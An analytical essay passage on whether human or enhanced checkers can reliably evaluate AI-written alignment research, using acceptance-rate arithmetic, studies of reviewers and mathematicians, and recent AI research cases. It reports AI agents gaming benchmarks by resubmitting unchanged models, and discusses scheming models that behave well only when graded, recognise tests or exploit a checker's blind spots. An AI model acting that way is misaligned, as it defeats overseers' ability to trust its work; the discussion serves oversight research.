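The strong version of the claim is that people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike wrote that if this is true, training AI systems on human ratings should in principle be enough to align the first system that does useful alignment research. He thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, but he was not certain that it would be false for those first systems.

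In the weak version, people are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them when they have the same AI assistance for both. Leike was fairly optimistic that this would be enough to supervise superhuman alignment research. In his 2023 talk, he explained why with the example of a bug in a large program. Finding the bug is hard, but if an assistant names the line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can check whether it is real. With a good enough assistant, people could then use any alignment research whose flaws they would recognise once pointed out, though this excludes flaws that no one can locate.

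The weak claim is only a comparison, so it could be true of a checker who passes a tenth of all unsound proposals. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the share of all proposals that are sound and the number of attempts the AI system gets.

### How often an accepted proposal is sound

Suppose that one in 100 of an AI system's proposals is sound, and that the checker passes 90% of the sound ones. If f is her false acceptance rate, the probability that an accepted proposal is sound is

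0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f)

For 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound, this gives:

| False acceptance rate | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Suppose one in 100 of an AI system's proposals is sound, and a checker accepts every sound proposal but also one in ten of the unsound ones. More than nine in ten of the proposals she accepts will be unsound. For 90% of them to be sound, she would have to cut her error rate about a hundredfold, accepting only one in 1,000 unsound proposals. Improving the AI system can achieve the same thing. If half of its proposals were sound, about 90% of those she accepted would be sound, even with her original error rate.

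Getting better at recognising sound work helps much less. If the first checker passed every sound proposal instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted proposals that are sound would rise only from 8% to 9%. Leike made the related point in the 2022 thread that a laboratory can make up for rejected good proposals by using more computing power to generate new ones. Suppose a very strict checker passes only 30% of sound proposals but just 0.01% of unsound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she accepts 30 that are sound and one that is not. A laboratory that wants 90 sound proposals can have the system write three times as many.

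Whether 90% is enough depends on what happens after a mistake. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. If he is right, a laboratory may discover in time that it has accepted an unsound proposal. If the first serious mistake could be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, one unsound proposal in ten is far too many.

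A laboratory would also struggle to find out which row of the table applied to it. In his talk, Leike proposed planting flaws in real answers and measuring how many of them evaluators find. To be 95% confident that a checker's false acceptance rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would have to plant about 3,000 flaws, and the checker would have to catch every one. Even then, the rate for natural flaws could be higher, because planted flaws may be easier to spot. Leike acknowledged this problem in an experiment where people had introduced the flaws.

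### Many attempts

An AI system can submit far more proposals than any human researcher. If one in 100 is always sound, this does not make the accepted proposals less reliable, since sound and unsound ones increase together. The danger is greater when the problem is beyond the system's ability, so that every attempt is unsound and anything the checker accepts is a mistake. The chance that she accepts at least one of n attempts is

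1 − (1 − f)^n

A checker with a false acceptance rate of 1% has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 unsound attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the system makes 1,000 attempts. When f is small, this chance depends almost entirely on f × n, the expected number of unsound attempts accepted, so making ten times as many attempts cancels out a tenfold reduction in the false acceptance rate. Making those attempts requires ten times the computing power. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a person would have to be to make a tenth as many of these errors.

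This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the checker has a blind spot on one problem in 100, where she accepts every unsound attempt, and that she accepts none on the other 99. Her average false acceptance rate is still 1%, but the chance that she accepts at least one of 100 unsound attempts at a randomly chosen problem is now also 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

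Dependence between attempts can also help the system. If flaws come in 100 equally common kinds and the checker always misses exactly one, a system that picks a kind at random each time has a 63% chance of getting an unsound proposal accepted within 100 attempts. A system that tracks her rejections and tries a new kind each time is certain to succeed within 100 attempts and needs about 50 on average. Training on her verdicts can have a similar effect, even without any intent to deceive her.

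A laboratory can limit the number of submissions, or tell the checker how many came before the one she is reading. Neither measure does much about attempts made during training, which may number many thousands.

Searching many ideas for the best one, as Leike planned, is less dangerous when the ideas differ in quality by degrees and the checker's errors are ordinary noise. Suppose her rating of an idea is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The idea she rates highest out of 100 will be, on average, 1.8 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in true quality. Out of a million, it will be 3.4 SDs above, so the longer search helps even though half of the variation in her ratings is error. If she halves the size of her errors, the figure for a million ideas rises to 4.3 SDs, and with no errors it would be 4.9. This works only if very large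 errors are rare. If even a handful of the million ideas contain a mistake that makes them look brilliant, she will rank those highest.

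## Which kinds of alignment research a person can check

How many unsound proposals a checker approves depends heavily on the kind of research she is checking. She can settle some claims by running an experiment and others by following a proof, but for some she can only think about the argument. Higher intelligence would not help equally with all of these, because the obstacle is sometimes a lack of time, knowledge of the field, or evidence that nobody has yet.

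### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Someone can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and trying to follow the physics, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They can also look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the reviews it went through. This is process-focused evaluation, and it doesn't require knowing any physics.

Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts this suspect could invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer hid on purpose. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the programmer is honest.

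People often have reasons to trust a colleague, but Carlsmith points out that such reasons may be harder to get for an AI system. The checker then has to rely more on reading the work itself. Someone good enough at checking colleagues' papers may therefore not be good enough at checking AI-written ones, even if the papers are no more difficult.

Developers can get some evidence about the process by experiment. Suppose they can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not of level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They can also try to read a system's aims from its internal workings. A scheming system could defeat the first method by behaving well on exactly the problems people can grade, and it might be able to mislead developers who use the second. If both methods worked reliably,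 people could accept research they couldn't follow, and they would have less need for enhanced checkers.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it, not by how hard it was to produce. Work that aims to improve a single clear number is the easiest to check. Ordinary science is harder to check, and people can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking about it. General relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares base their hope for enhanced humans on Einstein, so they are relying on a success in a field where others could find out whether he was right.

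### Research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 version of the study by Chen and colleagues, mainly uses benchmarks to check fixes for ten alignment failures. The failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

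The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure secret from the agents, and the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on all ten. Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, showed an improvement in almost every comparison. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers had also proposed methods. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

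A person can see that a method raised a score without understanding the method, but someone still has to check that the agents did not cheat. People could not inspect all 1,601 methods by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues gave most of this work to AI monitors. Before each run, one monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and another compared the code with the agent's written description of the method. A later search of the agents' records found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating, and it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

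A checker here is limited mainly by the evidence, because she needs to know whether the benchmarks capture the failure. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. In a further experiment on sycophancy, the researchers told agents to look for more novel methods. The winning method scored at least as well as usual on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit. A checker with only the benchmark scores could not have known this, however intelligent she was, though higher intelligence might help her choose better benchmarks or think of asking for the audit.

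### Research that someone has to interpret

Most experimental research has no single score. Carlsmith mentions a study in which researchers trained language models on insecure computer code, and the models became misaligned in other ways. People have to decide whether the experiment was well designed, what explains the result and what to test next. Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic about such research. Alignment researchers can repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer and examine a model's internal workings, whereas neuroscientists have only limited experimental access to the brain.

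*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work this checking takes. It describes a test, called a shadow evaluation, in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results. Both original papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles the data it was built for. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and were confident in their verdicts.

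One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Anyone who reasons carefully could have raised that objection. Nguyen also complained that the paper added little to two earlier studies, which he had to know to make that criticism. The other reviewer, David Africa, found the writing so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

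The authors had spent months on the same questions before they reviewed the agents' papers. Such in-depth reviews take days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review is less thorough. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had run the process again. These figures suggest that one ordinary review is weak evidence, though they are not false acceptance rates, since reviewers also disagree about what is interesting.

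AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also objected that testing six signals could not show that no signal works. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. A more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the test cannot show whether the strict reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

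Checkers of research like this are mainly short of time and knowledge. A more intelligent checker would probably learn an unfamiliar field faster and might think sooner of an experiment that would expose a mistake. The experiment then shows whether there is a mistake, so a less able checker who thought to ask for it would get the same answer.

### Proofs with and without a machine check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the company published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results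 had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Lean rejects arguments that fail because of a wrong sign, so a complete formal proof would have exposed this error before publication.

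Seventeen manuscripts were withdrawn or revised in the first days, but that is weak evidence of how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes an informed guess that most of the results are correct or repairable and that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

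Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI set up groups of outside experts to examine and explain some later results. One group of five physicists has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. They want to be convinced it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

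Enhanced checkers might be especially useful for proofs like these. A complete proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, so the limits are her time, training and ability to follow the reasoning. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. But a computer can now do part of this work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to the company's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, its model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

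### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions and assumptions. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader of the paper is following an argument that Lean has not checked.

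Readers must also check the exact wording of the theorem. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians have sometimes made fluids behave oddly by adding irregular outside forces, but the prize version of the problem allows only smooth ones. If a formal statement left out that condition, Lean could accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Readers must also compare the proof with what the company publicly claimed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published material claimed less than the announcement had.

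Mathematicians agree on what the Navier–Stokes problem is, but in alignment research it may be unclear what statement should be proved. Suppose an AI system proves that a model never gives harmful instructions in reply to a prompt of up to 50 words. The formal statement counts a reply as harmful only if it is one of 10,000 listed texts. The proof may be hundreds of pages long, but the proof assistant Lean has accepted it, so the checker needs to read only the page of definitions. She can see from them that the proof doesn't rule out the model giving any of those instructions with one word changed, or in reply to a prompt of 51 words.

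That gap is easy to see. It would be harder to see if the AI system had proved that a model is honest, with honesty defined as agreement between the model's answers and a measurement of its internal workings. The proof would be only as good as the measurement, and researchers do not know how well any such measurement captures what a model believes. A more intelligent checker might notice more gaps between a definition and its intended meaning. But if nobody has a good account of what it means for a model to believe something, she would have to work one out before she could say whether the definition was right.

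Formal proof also covers only a small part of the field now. Of the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate well, Carlsmith considers it less central than experiments.

### A case that honesty will last

Suppose an AI argues in writing that a lab's next model, which will have ten times the computing power of its current one, will be honest. The argument rests on five claims. Experiments can support each claim, but none is enough to establish it.

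| Claim | What an experiment can show | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The present model is honest | How often it lies on questions whose answers people know | Whether it is as honest when people cannot tell |
| Its honesty is a general habit | Whether it stays honest on new subjects and in disguised tests | Whether it is honest only because it cannot yet lie undetected |
| Honesty does not decline as models grow | The trend across smaller models | Whether the trend continues in a model that recognises tests |
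| The planned training does not reward concealment | What the same training does to a small model | Whether a more capable model would find rewards for concealment that the small one missed |
| The laboratory would notice if the model became dishonest | How often its tests detect dishonesty that researchers have planted | Whether dishonesty that develops by itself is as easy to detect |

Suppose the laboratory tests the claim about growth on four models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, and they lie on 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of the test questions. If the trend continues, the next model will lie on about 0.5%. But the laboratory would get the same figures if the fourth model were no more honest than the third and had learned to recognise, as tests, half of the questions on which it would otherwise have lied. Researchers can try to rule this out by disguising the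 questions better. If the figure stays at 1%, either it is accurate or the model has recognised the newly disguised questions too. More tests of this kind can't settle which explanation is right, so at some point the checker has to judge whether the second is too unlikely to worry about.

The claims can also fail together. A model that recognises tests would undermine every row of the table except perhaps the one about training.

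Once the larger model exists, the laboratory can test it directly. Carlsmith notes that questions about deceptive models that were once purely theoretical have already become partly testable this way. He counts research as conceptual if the tests are not available when people have to evaluate it, which is the case here because the laboratory has to decide before it trains the model. Even if the laboratory tested the model afterwards, it would still depend on the last claim in the table.

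A more intelligent checker might think of explanations missing from the case, or notice sooner that several claims share an assumption. But she could not supply observations of a model that does not exist, so even after careful study, her best verdict might be that nobody knows whether the larger model will be honest. That verdict would still be valuable. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a research programme that finds no solution, so that the laboratory knows it has failed, and one whose undetected errors leave the laboratory confident and wrong. A checker who sees that the case is inconclusive can prevent this false confidence if the laboratory is willing to wait.

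It would be hard to show that somebody is good at checking philosophical arguments. Carlsmith observes that philosophers often agree on which arguments are well made but much less on which conclusions are true, so there are few known answers to compare a person's verdicts with. He suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to test methods that help people find them. Researchers could also use these arguments to test whether more intelligent people find more of the mistakes without help.

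### Whether defining misalignment is harder than testing for it

So far, the checker has known roughly what she was looking for. One may object that knowing this is the hard part. Testing a model for misalignment may be fairly routine once people have said precisely what would count as misalignment, but nobody knows how to do that. Wentworth's refrigerator example shows the same difficulty on a small scale, since he could not write down what would make a refrigerator the best one for him.

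Chen and colleagues' definitions give this objection some support. They define power seeking as covert or harmful action for a "gratuitous" advantage. Suppose an AI agent runs a company's advertising and secretly opens a second account so that its campaign can continue if the first fails. Somebody has to decide whether that advantage is gratuitous or a sensible precaution, and the benchmark can only record the decision. The researchers also list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong. The agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark.

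However, people can often recognise misbehaviour that they could not define, and several imperfect measures may be enough. In the same experiments, no single benchmark captured the failure well enough, but methods that agents had developed on three to five benchmarks also worked on one the agents had never seen. This argument applies to failures that people have already observed or imagined. For other failures, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which ones will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using earlier generations as practice. That could work if new failures resemble old ones, but failures that only become possible in more capable systems may not resemble earlier ones.

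If the objection is right, enhanced people would be needed to do alignment research rather than check it. A checker can do useful work by finding loopholes in one definition of honesty after another, but she may still be unable to write a definition that has none. Writing one is research, which is the work Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to do.

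## General intelligence or domain expertise in finding errors

Raising a checker's general intelligence might help her follow arguments, but it would not teach her anything about alignment research, such as which mistakes are common.

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes models more honest. One checker notices that the last step of the argument needs an assumption that an earlier step dropped. She can see this only by following a hard argument and keeping its parts in mind. Another checker searches the training data for the benchmark questions, because she has seen leaked questions spoil such results. A third sees results for four models and, though nothing on the page is wrong, suspects an omission and asks why there are none for a fifth model that the laboratory uses in all its other papers.

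The ability to follow a hard argument looks most like general intelligence, and knowing about leaked questions is clearly domain expertise. It is less clear what leads someone to ask about the missing model.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. In the late 1990s, the BMJ, a British journal, sent 420 potential reviewers a paper with eight deliberate errors. The 221 who replied found a median of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

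*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial with about 600 of the journal's reviewers. The researchers disguised three published reports of clinical trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received the same material to study at home, and a control group got no training. The reviewers received the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

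On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. On the later papers, the averages were:

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Study at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The training helped somewhat at first, but by the third paper the differences were no longer statistically significant. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper, so the averages may understate what they could have found. This doesn't explain the results of reviewers who did not recommend rejection. On the second paper, they made up 24% of the untrained reviewers and 8% of those who had studied at home.

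Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this flaw. Reviewers were worse at spotting errors about the study's context. Randomisation is a standard topic in courses on clinical trials, so reviewers seem to have found the errors they had learned to look for.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* also reports a small benefit from training, with trained reviewers finding 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers finding 2.7. These figures come from a single trial and are so close to those for the BMJ's third paper that it is probably the same trial rather than independent confirmation.

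A one-day course is also a poor test of expertise, which takes years to acquire. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) looked at longer training by comparing the careers of 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal with the marks editors gave 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or in appraising research were almost useless for predicting the marks. Given one excellent review and one satisfactory one, a model using all the information about the reviewers would pick out the excellent one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

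This is weaker evidence against expertise than it seems. The editors marked the reviews without knowing how many errors each paper contained. They also chose reviewers whose expertise matched the paper, and the journal stopped using people who regularly got low marks. Everyone in the comparison was therefore a fairly good reviewer who knew the field, so we can't tell from the results how an outsider would have done.

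### Students and mathematicians read the same proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students to judge six short proofs while a device tracked their eye movements. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected these and the students did not, although the two groups spent about the same time reading.

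The two groups read differently, though. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. Students may be able to learn this habit. But research mathematicians have also been selected for ability many times, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of prior ability.

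Able people can quickly get stuck outside their own field. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave number theory arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of whom specialised in number theory. One was a correct proof from an expository journal, at about the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Four mathematicians could not decide whether one of its steps was justified. They had at most 45 minutes for this and three other advanced arguments, and might well have settled it with more time.

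The mathematicians also took shortcuts. Across all the arguments, they came across 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge, and accepted 122 of them at once without comment. In 19 other cases, they accepted a general claim after trying only examples. One of them was checking whether 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and accepted the claim.

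Testing a statement on simple examples probably works well for checking proofs by colleagues, whose false statements often fail on such examples. It may be less safe with an AI system trained on checkers' verdicts, because the system could learn to make false statements that hold in the cases people usually try.

Experts also know what their field accepts as a proof. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split six to six over a proof that left some of its assumptions unstated. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that when 109 mathematicians were shown a calculus argument, applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure ones. Some of these disagreements may come from errors that only some of the mathematicians noticed, but others seem to be about standards, and a checker would not know which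 standard to apply just by being more intelligent.

Mathematicians mostly agree about ordinary proofs. *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. According to the summary in Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, but more than 98% agreed about each of the other three. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement about what a sound safety case looks like.

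### Noticing what is missing

One mathematician in Weber's study read a proof that began by assuming a number was odd. He inferred that the author meant to treat odd and even numbers separately, and looked down the page for the even case. He knew to check for it because he knew what a complete proof of this type looks like.

People can also write that kind of knowledge down. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After some online training, each of them checked one manuscript with a tool that listed what a report should contain. These beginners caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' own reviewers had caught 20%. For cases in which a trial's main outcome differed from the registered one, the figures were 61% and 11%.

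The beginners also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the complete items, against 23% for the usual reviewers. The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had told them to look for these items. Some may have noticed an omission and not thought it worth mentioning.

*Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code that contained a security flaw. Asking reviewers to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw, and giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. Apparently many of them could recognise the flaw but didn't look for it unless asked.

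A good list or reminder can greatly help a checker find omissions that people already know about, and neither requires unusual intelligence. But medical researchers could write their list because decades of badly reported trials had shown them which omissions matter. Without such a list, the checker has to think of the omission herself. Higher intelligence might help her do so, but none of these experiments tested that.

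### Studies that measured ability

None of the studies of peer review and proof reading described here gave participants an intelligence test, so more direct evidence has to come from other kinds of work.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied a closely related question in a 2019 paper, *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They measured the working memory of 50 people, mostly professional programmers, and asked them to review code with planted defects. Working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, is closely related to general intelligence. People with more of it were moderately better at finding defects that required combining information from separate parts of the code. For example, one file might record a time in seconds while another reads it as milliseconds. For other defects, working memory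 made almost no difference.

We would expect this if intelligence mainly helps people follow complicated arguments. But 50 participants is a small sample, and working memory is only one part of general intelligence.

Programming experience does not guarantee good checking either. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. None of the developers found them all, and those with more experience were not reliably better.

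In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (1990), Bonner and Lewis gave practising auditors several tasks from their work and tested both their knowledge of each subject and their general problem-solving ability. Knowledge and ability together explained the auditors' performance better than their years of experience did. An auditor can work for ten years and rarely meet a particular type of error, so years of experience are a poor measure of what someone knows about it.

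The largest study is about forecasting, which is not the same as finding errors. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 political events. More intelligent people made more accurate forecasts, as did people who knew more about politics and people trained in probabilistic reasoning. Forecasting resembles the judgement a checker has to make about a model that does not exist yet, because both require weighing incomplete evidence without expecting a proof. But the forecasters, unlike the checker, found out within months whether they had been right.

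### Clever people outside their field

GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of how far ability can replace knowledge. Rein and colleagues (2023) had experts write the questions and then tested other people on them. Those who had a doctorate in the right field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

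The non-experts were probably well above average in intelligence, yet even with web access they scored only nine percentage points above guessing. But Rein and colleagues wanted questions that non-experts could not look up, and paid the question writers extra when non-experts answered wrongly. The gap between experts and non-experts is therefore larger than it would be on ordinary scientific questions.

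Half an hour is also very little time to learn a field. One of the better arguments for intelligence is that it speeds up learning, and scores on general ability tests predict how well people do in job training. An enhanced outsider might therefore do badly on GPQA today but catch up with the experts in two years, when most people would need five. Nobody has measured how much time someone several standard deviations above today's researchers would save.

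### Why ability can seem unimportant among professionals

Comparisons among professionals can make ability look less important than it is. If a university admits only people with high test scores, its students will differ much less in ability than the general population, and ability will explain less of the difference in their results. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation between ability and performance in the whole population, and u is the SD of ability among the professionals as a fraction of the SD in the population, then the correlation among the professionals is

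r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

This formula assumes that people were selected on ability alone and that each additional point of ability improves performance by the same amount at every level. Suppose the correlation between IQ and finding errors is 0.5 in the general population, and that professional reviewers vary half as much in IQ. The correlation among reviewers is then only 0.28, and the share of the variation in performance that IQ explains falls from 25% to less than 8%. But each additional IQ point still improves a reviewer's performance as much as anyone else's, so enhancement could have a large benefit even if the correlation among experts is weak.

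Small differences in ability seem to matter even within the top 1%. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have spent decades following people who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at around age 13. Those in the top quarter of this group, about 1 in 400 people overall, earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers than those in the bottom quarter. High scores at 13 may have led to opportunities that explain part of this difference. People who produce more research also may not be better at finding other people's mistakes.

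*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) argued that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. With more cautious corrections, it estimated a correlation of 0.31 between general ability tests and job performance, down from the standard figure of 0.51. The estimate for job knowledge tests was 0.40.

Knowledge seems to predict performance better than ability does. But more intelligent people usually acquire knowledge faster, so some of the advantage of knowledgeable workers is an indirect effect of ability. A study that compares equally knowledgeable people leaves this effect out. We can use such a study to estimate how much enhancement would help an expert who learns nothing further, but it will underestimate the benefit to someone with years of learning ahead of her.

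Ability might also matter less once somebody has become an expert. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) found a correlation of 0.32 between reasoning ability and skill among unranked chess players, but only 0.14 among ranked ones. Experienced players may rely less on reasoning because they recognise positions that beginners have to work out. Or ranked players may simply differ less from each other, which would make the lower figure another example of range restriction. The two correlations are consistent with both explanations. Enhancement would do little for experts if the first is right, but could help them as much as it helps beginners if the second is.

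### Enhanced novices and enhanced experts

People become expert at finding errors by learning which of their judgments were wrong. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour may find out when the patient returns, but an alignment researcher who wrongly accepts an argument that a model is honest may never find out. After ten years she may be more confident but no better at judging such arguments.

However, much of the expertise checkers need does exist. Statisticians know how to interpret a result chosen as the best of 150, and machine learning researchers know that test questions leak into training data. Laboratories can also plant flaws in research and tell checkers afterwards which ones they missed.

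People who are expert at finding human mistakes may not be as good at finding an AI system's mistakes, such as the revealing file name that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. A laboratory could list such mistakes, as medical researchers did, and Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest that even beginners could then catch many of them. This would be far cheaper than enhancing anyone. But if the laboratory trains its AI system on the checkers' verdicts, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones not on the list.

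Higher intelligence would probably help most with these remaining errors, especially those that a checker can find only by comparing distant parts of an argument. Such errors probably make up a larger share of the total in a young field than in an old one, because people have had less time to list the errors that checkers should look for. Intelligence is therefore more important relative to domain expertise in alignment research, which is a young field, although the direct evidence for this is little more than one small study of programmers.

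How much a checker gains from enhancement may then depend on what she already knows. Suppose she catches a flaw only if she looks closely at the right step and also recognises what is wrong with it. Expertise tells her where to look, and enhancement improves her chance of recognising the flaw from 50% to 80%. With some invented figures for the rest, this gives:

| Checker | Looks at the right step | Recognises the flaw there | Catches the flaw |
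|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Enhanced novice | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Expert | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Enhanced expert | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The same enhancement adds 6 percentage points for the novice and 24 for the expert, and the ordinary expert still catches far more flaws than the enhanced novice. If intelligence also helped the enhanced novice work out where to look, so that she looked at the right step half the time, she would catch 40% of the flaws, as many as the ordinary expert. GPQA suggests that half is optimistic for someone who is new to a field, but it may be realistic after a year or two of study.

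A laboratory would therefore do best to enhance people who are already good alignment researchers. That requires a treatment that works in adults. People enhanced before birth would first have to grow up and learn the field. They would probably learn it quickly, but their teachers may not know the right answers to questions that nobody can test.

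## What experiments with human judges show about the judge

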